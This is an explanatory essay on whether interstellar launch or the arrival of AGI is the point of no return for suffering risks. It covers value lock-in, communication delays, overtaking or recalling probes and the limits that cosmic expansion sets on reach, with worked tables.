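# Interstellar Launch or AGI: Which Is the Point of No Return for Suffering Risks?

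## What are suffering risks, and what would count as a point of no return?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Philosophers and researchers who study the far future began to treat s-risks as a distinct subject in the 2010s, and two future events soon dominated the discussion. One is the launch of self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that use the material around another star to build industry and copies of themselves. The other is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. Some writers expect a civilization to lose its power to correct terrible outcomes at launch, because no government can rule across light-years. Others think it loses that power earlier, when AGI makes it possible to build institutions that never change their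 aims.

### Suffering risks

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea of suffering risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), crediting the essayist Brian Tomasik with the term. They found the older term "existential risk" inadequate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied it in 2002 to any outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, so it covers both an empty universe and one full of torment. Althaus and Gloor also describe a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. Only about one in ten billion individuals would be unhappy, so the civilization's potential would be nearly intact and Bostrom's term would hardly apply, even though 10^25 is more than a quadrillion times the present human population.

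An earlier version of the essay measured s-risks against all the suffering in Earth's history. The current text, from a 2019 edit, defines them as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people can still influence. Under this definition, an event that caused more suffering than all of Earth's history could fail to count if the rest of the future was expected to be far worse. The older standard is fixed, so it is more useful for asking when a risk becomes uncorrectable. Max Daniel used it in a talk that the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks* (2017), and added that the suffering must be severe as well as vast.

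Tobias Baumann (2017), who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, uses factory farming as a model for how s-risks could arise. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but they do because people have the technology to produce cheap meat this way and are indifferent to the suffering it involves. Baumann worries that the same combination could recur with artificial minds, which may be economically useful and hard to empathise with, while nobody has a reliable test for sentience. An s-risk by definition involves suffering several factors of ten greater than today's, so factory farming itself is too small to qualify.

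That last point comes from Baumann (2018), *A typology of s-risks*, which also sorts s-risks by what produces the suffering. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes suffering that nobody sought. Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, whether from sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat in a conflict. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when animals live and die in misery on many planets. Baumann finds the natural kind least worrying, since nobody has seen any sign of alien life. If humans carried wild animals to other planets, though, the resulting suffering would count as incidental. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists this spread of wild animals among the ways space colonization would probably multiply suffering.

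### AGI, superintelligence and lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines what AGI could make permanent. It first circulated in 2022, and the research group Forethought released it in 2023. They define AGI as a system that can match every human at every task, in both quality and cost. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. They think roughly human-level systems, and perhaps weaker ones, would be enough to make permanent institutions feasible. They don't claim this would happen as soon as AGI arrives, since developers might need more time to build AI with the right stabilizing features.

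Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations, while still treating things like the weather as chance. On this definition, human extinction is a lock-in, and so is a future in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

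Global value lock-in is the special case that concerns values. It happens when powerful actors, who might have ended up with any of many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt one from outside it. The colonization example need not meet this definition, because scattered colonies may keep every value their founders brought and invent more. The launch instead closes off the prospect of a common authority, whereas an AGI-run institution that governs everyone locks in values. Much of the dispute about deadlines comes from treating these two kinds of lock-in as one.

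In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this because it raises the question "impossible for whom?". If someone builds a mind that dislikes a certain change, it is hard to say whether that change is possible for the mind. The three admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled opinion of people who have thought for a very long time and would still listen to a good argument.

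In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he prefers to avoid the term. Describing lock-in as a state that society cannot leave excludes what he regards as some of the central cases, in which people with power shape a society a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely, even though they could change their minds. He therefore looks for effects that history could easily have avoided, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably alter how good the future is likely to be. His example is a contest between the United States and China to become the world's dominant power after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following ages, but the result of the contest could still affect how well things go.

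### Points of no return

A point of no return is the time after which nobody has an appreciable chance of changing a given outcome. This is stricter than lock-in, which requires only that the range of likely futures shrink a good deal. To locate it, we can track how likely Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's imaginary observer thinks it is that someone will ever prevent or end the outcome. The point of no return comes when this probability drops below some low threshold, say 1 per cent, and stays there. The probability depends on what people will do as well as what they can do, which reflects MacAskill's concern. A ruler who could stop an atrocity with one order, but never will, adds nothing to the chance of its ending.

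Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of ending some terrible practice is 60 per cent before AGI, 5 per cent after it and 0.1 per cent after the first launch. Launch is then the point of no return, although nearly all of the chance was lost at AGI. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about which event was decisive, because one means the last chance to act and the other means the largest drop in the odds. The point of no return also may not coincide with any event. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution might secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and so on, with no sharp moment at which its values became permanent.

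The claim that an outcome "cannot be corrected" can mean several different things. One is that correction is physically impossible. For example, a colony around another star might run its mines on artificial minds that suffer. The colony may be so far away that the expansion of the universe, which Baumann notes limits reachable space, carries it beyond any ship or signal from home. No later discovery or change of heart at home would then help.

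Correction may instead be possible but take too many resources or do too much harm. Ships could reach the mines, but the colonists might benefit from defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, or a war might cause more suffering than it ended. Better technology or a bargain could later make correction feasible.

Correction may instead be easy, but nobody with power wants it. The colony's rulers could quickly close the mines. MacAskill describes a dictatorship after AGI that does not need to watch its citizens, because its founders designed them to endorse the regime. Only a change in the rulers' values would help, which is what defenders of the AGI argument expect a well-built institution to prevent.

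Arguments about interstellar launch tend to start from the speed of light and conclude that reversal would be difficult rather than impossible, since a home authority might still reach a nearby colony after some decades. Arguments about AGI are mostly about whether the ruling institution would want to change course. Difficulty also matters for everyone outside that institution, who might badly want change but lack the means to force it.

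Each outcome also has its own point of no return, so one civilization can have many. If a ship leaves with livestock aboard and the home planet abolishes factory farming a century later, people at home may be unable to end the practice on the world the ship settles. Cruelty imposed by a single world government may become impossible to correct before any ship exists. Working out which s-risks become irreversible at launch and which do so earlier requires detailed analysis, and it would be surprising if they all had the same date.

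### The two claims

According to the launch claim, a civilization can still correct its worst mistakes until self-sustaining probes leave for other stars. After that it loses central correction, the ability of a home authority to detect, forbid and reverse what a colony does. Émile Torres argued this in a 2018 *Futures* article on space colonization and suffering risks. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) summarizes the core argument that nobody can create an interstellar Leviathan, Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to keep the peace, so a colonized galaxy would slide into a war of all against all. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* illustrates the problem with police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on his blog Overcoming Bias,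 that one group of descendants who escape control and keep expanding can undo every success elsewhere. In June 2025 Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* called for a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved galactic governance, which he thinks may take a superintelligence.

The AGI claim places the point of no return before interstellar launch. Once AI can do all the work of running and defending an institution, those in charge can give it a set of values and expect it to pursue them for millions of years. Any probes it later sends out will carry the same values, so launch only spreads values already chosen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the technical case in 2022, and MacAskill built on it in August 2025, but neither work goes as far as this claim. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that permanent institutions are feasible and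 say little about how likely anyone is to build them. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, leaving two-thirds open, and he lists space settlement among the causes.

The launch side also has critics and doubts. Milan Ćirković replied to Torres within the year. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Cirkovic, 2018) accepts that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of the cosmic future but calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Stone concedes that the first launch may not be the point of no return, because a faster ship could overtake a slow one. His later post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, online by early 2026, describes three successive contests. One actor might win control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines; failing that, of the Solar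 System through a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun; failing that, of the galaxy by expanding first. He thinks the contests for the Earth and the Solar System matter most. In the most recent contribution, a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space.

Of these writers, only Torres put suffering risks in the title. Stone mainly fears the destruction of a galactic civilization, but also argues that its government must prevent astronomical suffering. MacAskill writes about the quality of the future in general. Applying Stone's and MacAskill's arguments to suffering risks therefore takes an extra step.

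Whether the point of no return is interstellar launch or AGI determines how long people have to settle questions about suffering, such as which minds can suffer and what colonies must never be allowed to do to them. Stone cites a forecast from the site Metaculus that puts the median date for the first interstellar mission at 2248, with a 25% chance of a date before 2116 and a 25% chance of one after 2500. If launch is the point of no return, several generations could work on these questions, unless AGI speeds up spaceflight. MacAskill thinks it is at least reasonably likely that AGI will arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and lead to many other inventions in the following years or decades. If AGI is the point of no return, people may have less than the length of a career to settle these questions.

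It also determines how much a delay would help. Torres wants colonization put off for as long as possible, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests postponing widespread space settlement to keep options open. If an institution with fixed values already governs the Earth, postponement achieves little, since the same institution will launch the same probes later. People who accept the AGI claim need answers to moral questions sooner, or some assurance that values can still change after AGI. Those answers may be hard to get in time. Stone gives humanity a 10 to 30 per cent chance of working through the hard moral questions, including what consciousness is, and most of the successes he imagines depend on an aligned superintelligence to speed up the thinking.

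## Why might interstellar launch end central correction?

People who treat interstellar launch as the point of no return start from the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a home government learns of events at another star years late at best. They also guess that settlers will grow unlike the people they left, that a settled star may take too many resources to conquer, and that settlers will send out their own ships, so that one launch leads to millions of colonies nobody at home chose. Critics have disputed all three guesses, and some doubt that the delay matters as much as it seems to.

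### Delay

A colony's distance sets the minimum delay before a response from home can reach it. The table below shows the delays if news of an abuse leaves the colony at once, the home government responds the day it hears, and its ships fly at a quarter of the speed of light, the speed Torres assumes in Nautilus.

| Where the abuse happens | News reaches home after | An order to stop arrives after | Ships from home arrive after |
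|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 21 years |
| Gliese 581 (20.4 light-years) | 20 years | 41 years | 102 years |
| The opposite edge of the Milky Way (about 100,000 light-years) | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 500,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 12.5 million years |

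Torres concludes that no government could run police and courts over such distances. Ćirković objects that this treats very different delays alike. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, a delay he calls trivial. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which he compares with the delays of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would have even some of the effects Torres describes. The comparison with empires is generous, since a Roman governor could usually hear from the capital within weeks or months. But he is right that a colony four light-years away poses a different problem from one across the galaxy.

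Delay also matters less for lasting suffering than for crime. Police who arrive three weeks after a robbery are too late to stop it, but a cruel industry that would otherwise run for a million years is still worth stopping after twenty years.

Cruelty in a distant colony is harder to detect. Unless the home government has observers there, it sees only what the colony transmits, and the people who run a cruel industry have strong reasons not to report it. The government could post a governor and a garrison, but a commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post asked why they would obey a distant authority when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. Hanson notes that distant colonists can't take part in government as equals without greatly slowing every decision.

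### Divergence

Torres expects colonies to diverge biologically and culturally. Natural selection would differ on each new planet or spacecraft, and settlers could change themselves much faster by using technology to rebuild their bodies and brains. Separate populations would also develop their own languages, religions and governments. In Nautilus, Torres adds that some of these descendants may come to doubt that others are conscious. This may be the most worrying part for suffering risks, since few people feel a duty to avoid harming something they think has no feelings.

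Torres's 2018 paper is mainly about war, though. Hobbes held that people with no common power over them fight for resources, out of fear, and to win a reputation that deters attack. In Danaher's reconstruction on Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres gives three reasons why no such power could govern space: divergence, distance and new weapons. Danaher points out that these reasons show only that a catastrophic war would be possible, while Torres sometimes seems to want to show that it would be likely. Torres also considers whether colonies might keep the peace without a common power, as some scholars think democracies and trading partners do on Earth, but replies that colonies may not be democratic or trade with each other.

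Ćirković argues that natural selection produced aggression and territoriality, and that beings who no longer evolve that way would lose them. This gives little reassurance about any particular colony, because people who can design their successors can also choose to keep the aggression. His stronger reply is that most of the divergence Torres fears would happen on Earth anyway, where enemies are far easier to reach, so the argument against colonization is really an argument against diversity and would justify repression at home.

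Danaher doubts that isolation leads to war, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This is a good argument against expecting war, but the same indifference would probably also keep colonies from rescuing victims of cruelty in other colonies.

### Conquest

Even if people at home do care, they may be unable to act. Ćirković expects the defenders of a star system to have an enormous advantage in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and attackers could get the same resources more easily from billions of undefended stars. Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argues in a comment on Stone's post that defenders could protect a target by moving it unpredictably, because an attacker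 has to focus a great deal of energy on something small and very distant. He tentatively puts the chance that attackers would have the advantage below 50 per cent.

Ćirković offers the defenders' advantage as reassurance about the wars Torres fears. But the same advantage would protect a colony that tortured its inhabitants. Aviel Parrack, also commenting on Stone's post, imagines people sending ships to fight a just war against "eternal torture" and finding there is nothing they can do.

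Stone thinks that attackers will eventually have the advantage. He notes that countries take centuries to build and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He can't imagine a defence against self-replicating probes that study a star's defences and redesign themselves to beat them. He accepts, though, that defenders may do better until civilizations can use a star's whole energy output. If he is right, a home government could still force a cruel colony to stop, but the colony could also attack home, and the rescue might kill on a huge scale.

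### Spread, and the temptation to ban it

Stone thinks that one self-propagating mission would almost inevitably produce a galactic civilization eventually, unless people caught up with it early. Hanson explains why a central government would find this hard to tolerate. He expects strong global government within a few centuries, because human organizations have kept growing and most people want more regulation when they face big problems. Such a government might manage economic competition, population growth and value drift (gradual, unplanned change in a society's values).

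An independent colony could abandon any of these policies. Its descendants could then multiply, outcompete industries at home and spread to further stars, so a single escape could undo every success elsewhere. Hanson thinks this danger grows with the number of colonies, the distances between them and the power of their technology. The authorities would therefore be tempted to ban colonization beyond the distance they could manage. They would also have a selfish motive, since independent colonies would lower their status.

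Hanson forecasts conflict between such a government and rebels who want to expand. He notes that a civilization that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, perhaps in a billion years. Ćirković similarly argues that giving up the stars leaves them to other species, and that nobody can guarantee aliens would inflict less suffering.

A ban also has to hold for as long as anyone wants it to work. Another reader of Hanson's post observed that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero for ever. Even a ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any century would more likely than not fail within about 70,000 years. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik instead advises people who want to reduce suffering to let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards.

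### Is Mars already too far?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney sees the danger much closer to Earth. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues against any space settlement for now. Stone, citing the book from memory, says Deudney treats a self-sustaining Mars colony as the point of no return for space expansion, because it would diverge from Earth culturally and escape its control. According to *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024), Deudney fears this because he expects any Mars colony to eventually turn on Earth in a war that could threaten civilization. He considers ambitious expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries".

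*Dark Skies* (Roy, 2020), a review of Deudney's book of the same name, describes two of his other worries, which have more to do with suffering. Because their life support is fragile, space settlements might have to control their inhabitants so tightly that they became tiny totalitarian states. And even if nearly every settlement agreed not to re-engineer human beings, a single isolated one could still do so and produce something hostile to the rest.

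Mars is only 3 to 22 light-minutes from Earth, so the speed of light is a weak reason to place the threshold there. Ćirković calls it naïve to think that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will. Once a colony could sustain itself, Earth would mainly lose the power to withhold supplies, but reaching that stage could take a long time. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that building a colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. Roy thinks settlements would probably have to keep importing plants, animals and microbes from Earth. A critic in The Space Review complains that Deudney never shows how theories of geopolitics would have to change for societies spread through space.

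Governing many settlements might still be very hard. Roy doubts that one government could control thousands of them, some in the Oort cloud, the shell of comets far beyond the planets. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford proposes organizing the Earth, and later several planets, on federal principles. According to Milligan, Deudney rejects world government as authoritarian.

Roy also gives a reason to want colonies that Earth can't control. He argues that nobody inside North Korea can overthrow its government, and that only outside pressure could force it to moderate its actions. A world government of that kind would face no outside pressure unless it came from colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt. While the launch argument concerns how people at home could help the victims of a cruel colony, Roy's point is that a colony might one day help victims at home.

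### One failure anywhere

Stone's 2025 post relies more on probability than on politics. He lists ten kinds of disaster that might destroy a civilization no matter how many stars it occupied. One is self-replicating machines built to kill. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space falls into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. He thinks the most likely motive for setting off such a disaster would be to end astronomical suffering. But the motive matters little to his argument, because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if enough people take it for long enough.

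The formula for this is short. Let p be the chance that one star system triggers such a disaster in a given century, N the number of systems and T the number of centuries. The chance that one system gets through one century without triggering a disaster is 1 − p. If the risks are independent, the chance that all the systems get through all the centuries is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × T times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

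1 − (1 − p)^(N·T).

In a reply to Stone on the forum, Toby Ord calculated that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of risk every century. To keep the risk for the whole galaxy at 1 per cent per century, each system would have to reduce its own to one in ten trillion. He counts independently governed systems rather than people because good governance can protect a system from its most reckless citizens.

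Settlement also protects a civilization, because survivors on one planet can resettle another. Ord illustrated the trade-off with a model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. If at least one planet survives a century, its people restore the others. The totals are as follows.

| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately in a century | Chance that one destroys all in a century | Total |
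|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.0015% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.00071% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 63% | 63% |

The total is lowest at six planets. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, and other numbers would move the minimum.

Michael St. Jules questioned the assumption of independence. He argued that we don't know what kind of universe we live in, and that the chance of a given disaster can't exceed the chance that our universe is vulnerable to it. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible. If it isn't possible, a trillion colonies trying for a billion years would never cause it, so the cumulative probability can't rise above 50 per cent. Stone replied that a galactic civilization would need the equivalent of a coin that always lands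 heads, and that he didn't know how it could tell this from a coin that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time.

Finnveden also pointed out that the 50 per cent came from a survey about whether vacuum decay was possible in principle, and that the same survey gave much lower odds that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can predict how one would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

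Ćirković had raised a similar doubt about Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and it would take tens of millions of years. These objections weaken Stone's case but do not refute it, because he needs only one of his ten dangers to be real. When asked what "probably" in his title meant, Stone said just over 50 per cent.

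### What a galactic government would need

Stone lists six requirements for a government that could prevent such disasters and also prevent astronomical suffering:

1. It spreads ahead of civilization, or at least along with it, wherever settlers can go.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-ending disaster or to astronomical suffering.
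4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilizations and join or cooperate with them.

Stone compares the knowledge and power this task requires to God's, so he thinks it may take a superintelligence. The government has to travel with the settlers, so it may have to exist before they leave, which is why he proposes the ban. He takes the requirement to prevent astronomical suffering seriously enough to suggest a "back door" that would permit a galaxy-ending disaster if the government failed to meet it.

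Several commenters thought these demands were easier to meet than Stone did. A user named Buck expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law, which would work only if the monitors kept their purpose over very long periods. Finnveden agreed, and added that because interstellar travel is so slow and difficult, very capable AI would probably be developed first, with plenty of time to find solutions. Stone replied that AI might speed up technology more than wisdom, and that people might launch too hastily.

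Ord suggested making most settlements incapable of causing a galactic disaster. They might have no people, low-technology societies, or people living in virtual worlds that can't affect anything outside. This could protect the galaxy, but by itself it would do little to prevent suffering, since people could still be miserable in those virtual worlds.

An arrangement looser than central correction might be enough to limit suffering. In his reply to Parrack, Stone proposed observing inhabited systems closely and alerting their neighbours to bad behaviour, so that suffering would not last for millennia. He conceded that this could cause wars. But it would not require a central authority, and the delay in responding would depend on the distance to the nearest willing neighbour rather than to Earth.

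### How much of the galaxy goes wrong?

Stone's requirements treat destruction and suffering alike, but his arithmetic applies differently to each. A bubble of vacuum decay that starts at one star eventually destroys the others, whereas cruelty in one system harms only the beings there unless it spreads. We therefore need to know the chance of at least one failure anywhere to assess either risk, and for suffering we also need to know what share of systems fail.

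Suppose a million systems each have a one-in-a-million chance, p, of falling into some terrible practice per century, and that these failures are independent and permanent but do not spread. The chance of at least one failure in the first century is then 63 per cent. But the chance that any particular system has failed after T centuries is only 1 − (1 − p)^T, because the number of other systems does not affect it.

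| Time since settlement | Chance that at least one system has failed | Expected share of systems that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 years | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | effectively 100% | 1% |
| 100 million years | effectively 100% | 63% |
| 1 billion years | effectively 100% | 99.995% |

In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Torres says that with so many future beings, "someone somewhere" would run simulations full of agony. That may well be true, but we can infer little from it about how common such simulations would be. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the good simulations, and adds that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and elsewhere even if humans never leave.

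Whether a single failed system is already a catastrophe depends partly on definitions. With a large enough population, it could contain more suffering than Earth's whole history, which would make it a suffering risk by the fixed standard. By the Center on Long-Term Risk's current, relative definition, one system in a million might not count. Stone and Parrack reject weighing it this way. Stone writes that we shouldn't accept a mostly great future in which some star systems suffer, even if its expected value is positive.

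The last column also shows why permanence matters. If nobody can reverse a failure, even a small risk eventually leaves nearly every system in a failed state. If each failure lasted only a thousand years before someone ended it, about ten systems in the million would be in a failed state at any time, however long the civilization lasted. The home government could end a failure, but so could neighbours or the victims themselves. Launch therefore does the most harm if it removes all of these remedies, whereas a loss of central control removes only one.

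The 1 per cent figure could be far too low if failures spread. A cruel colony might conquer its neighbours, or settle empty star systems faster than kinder colonies. The assumption that colonies fail independently may also be wrong. If every colony started out indifferent to artificial minds, all million systems might go wrong for the same reason.

A central government makes this kind of common failure more likely, since one that met Stone's six requirements would control every system. If it turned cruel, every system would suffer at once, and by design nobody could overthrow it. Ćirković thinks that history's greatest evils came from people who forced uniformity on others. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that such a government would permanently impose the terrible practice everywhere, and that otherwise it would prevent it completely. The expected share of failed systems is then 5 per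 cent from the start. With the numbers above, independent colonies would stay below that share for about five million years and then exceed it.

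## Can a probe be recalled or overtaken after launch?

People at home keep some influence over a colony after launch, for a time that depends mainly on how fast the probe travels. The comparison between independent colonies and a galactic government assumed that they lose all of it at launch. They can send a faster ship, whose crew or machines can act even if the colonists object. They can also send a message, which travels at the speed of light but works only if its recipients act on it.

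### Overtaking a slow ship

Suppose a ship leaves for a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). The trip takes 100 years. A ship travelling at 0.9c takes only about 11 years, so it can leave almost 89 years later and still arrive first. If it leaves 50 years later, its crew have 39 years to set up a government before the slower ship arrives. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 short story "Far Centaurus", a crew takes 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it.

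Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, looked at the problem from the travellers' side. He described an incentive trap, in which people keep putting off departure because they expect faster ships to pass them. His "wait calculation" finds the departure date that gets a ship there soonest. If the trip would take τ₀ years with today's ships, and speeds grow by a fraction r each year, a ship that leaves t years from now arrives after

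t + τ₀/(1 + r)^t years.

Waiting delays departure but shortens the trip. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated that top speeds grew by about 4.72 per cent a year between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, if a ship leaving now would take 100 years to reach a star, one leaving after 15 years would arrive in year 65, one leaving after 33 years in year 55, and one leaving after 60 years in year 66. At first, each year of waiting takes more than four years off the trip. Once the trip is down to about 22 years, another year of waiting saves only about a year, and waiting longer delays arrival.

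Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, 6 light-years away. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Heller gives a total of 712 years for the same example. He warns that small changes in the growth rate change the answers dramatically, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

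The 22-year figure also matters to a government that wants to overtake a ship already under way. If the ship needs more than 22 years to arrive and speeds keep growing at the historical rate, someone will eventually build a faster ship that arrives first. If it needs less, overtaking it would take a sudden leap in speed. For Alpha Centauri, a 22-year trip requires a speed of about 0.2c. Kennedy thought a leap large enough to justify waiting was unlikely, but he wasn't considering how AGI might advance engineering.

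Stone concedes that the first launch may not be the point of no return. A mission sent in the next couple of decades would fly far below the speed of light, and its settlers probably wouldn't hurry on to the next star. He expects that a faster mission, sent after AI had transformed technology, could catch up with the settlers and persuade them to join a common government. He says this plan has "bad vibes" and accepts that the settlers might be able to defend their system if they refused. In a reply to Finnveden, he added that catching up would become challenging if the settlers built self-replicating probes.

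Suppose each probe flies 10 light-years at 0.1c, then spends 50 years building copies that do the same. The frontier advances 10 light-years every 150 years, or 0.067c on average. If the home civilization launches its own self-replicating probes 500 years later, at 0.9c and with the same 50-year stops, they advance at about 0.16c. They reach the frontier some 840 years after the first launch, 56 light-years out. But if the colonists have meanwhile learned to build 0.9c probes too, the pursuers never gain on them. Pursuit therefore works only while the home civilization has better technology, and colonists with their own AGI might not stay behind for long.

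Some interstellar probes would not need to be pursued. Breakthrough Starshot, the project Heller had in mind, is a proposal to use lasers to push sails weighing a few grams to 0.2c. The sails would fly past Alpha Centauri without stopping, so they could not found a colony there.

### Catching a fast probe with a message

A probe at 0.99c leaves little room for a chase, so people at home would have to rely mostly on radio or laser signals. Suppose the probe leaves at speed v and home sends a message D years later. After t years, counted from the probe's launch, the probe has covered a distance vt. The message has been travelling for only t − D years and has covered c(t − D). It catches the probe when the two distances are equal:

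vt = c(t − D), which gives t = D/(1 − v/c).

A light-speed message sent one year after a probe launches at 0.99c gains only 0.01 light-years on it per year, so it catches up 100 years after launch, when the probe is 99 light-years away.

Most targets are nearer than that, so we also need to know which messages reach the destination before the probe. If the star is a distance L away, the probe arrives after L/v years and the message after D + L/c. The message arrives first only if D is less than L/v − L/c.

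| Speed of probe | A message sent one year late catches it after | Distance from home by then | Latest message that beats it to a star 10 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.1 years | 0.11 light-years | 90 years after launch |
| 0.5c | 2 years | 1 light-year | 10 years |
| 0.9c | 10 years | 9 light-years | 13 months |
| 0.99c | 100 years | 99 light-years | 37 days |
| 0.999c | 1,000 years | 999 light-years | 3.7 days |

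For the 0.99c probe, people at home have 37 days to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do and transmit the order. The probe is moving away so fast that it receives the signal at about a fourteenth of the original frequency, and its receiver has to allow for that. An order to return is unlikely to work, because the probe would need enough fuel to stop and then accelerate towards home. A realistic order would tell it to shut down, or to build nothing when it arrives.

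The time limit for sending a recall message grows with the distance to the probe's destination. If a probe travels at 0.99c to a star 100,000 light-years away, a message sent a thousand years after launch would still arrive first. Self-replicating probes are also easier to catch than their top speed suggests, because a message gains on them faster when they stop to build copies.

In a comment on Stone's post, Jelle Donders suggested that probes flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly 2c. Since no cause travels faster than c, he reasoned, a disaster that struck one could never reach the other. This is a common mistake, and Dan Keys corrected it. Speeds close to that of light don't simply add. If two probes each leave home at 0.7c, the speed of one as measured from the other is

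(0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.94c.

If two probes leave home in opposite directions at 0.7c, the gap between them grows by 1.4 light-years a year as measured from home, but nothing travels at that speed. A message sent from one probe a year after launch starts 1.4 light-years behind the other and gains 0.3 light-years a year on it, so it arrives 4.7 years later. The same calculation works for any speeds below c, so in a universe that did not expand, two colonies could always exchange messages eventually.

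### Probes to other galaxies

Over very large distances, however, the expansion of the universe changes the answer. Keys quoted a chatbot's estimate that the two probes would lose contact after about 20 billion years. Figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) suggest an earlier date. If both probes keep up their speed, the last message that can get from one to the other is sent a little over three billion years after launch.

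Ord starts from the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Space stretches while light crosses it, so light sent from Earth never reaches a galaxy that is too far away. The limit is now 16.5 billion light-years, measured by galaxies' current distances. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, and no ship or signal from Earth can ever reach anything beyond it.

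Gravity binds the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, tightly enough to resist the expansion of the universe, so ships and messages can travel between them for as long as the group lasts. About three galaxies outside the group pass out of reach every year, and in roughly 150 billion years no galaxy outside it will be reachable. Expansion will never put a colony in our own galaxy out of reach, and a ship launched from here at less than about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light can't leave the Milky Way.

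Ord points out that a traveller who wants to return, or even report back, can go only 8.2 billion light-years, because the outward and return trips together can't exceed the 16.5 billion light-years that light can cover one way. About 2 billion galaxies are that close. A correction sent from home can reach a galaxy further away only if it leaves before the probe lands there.

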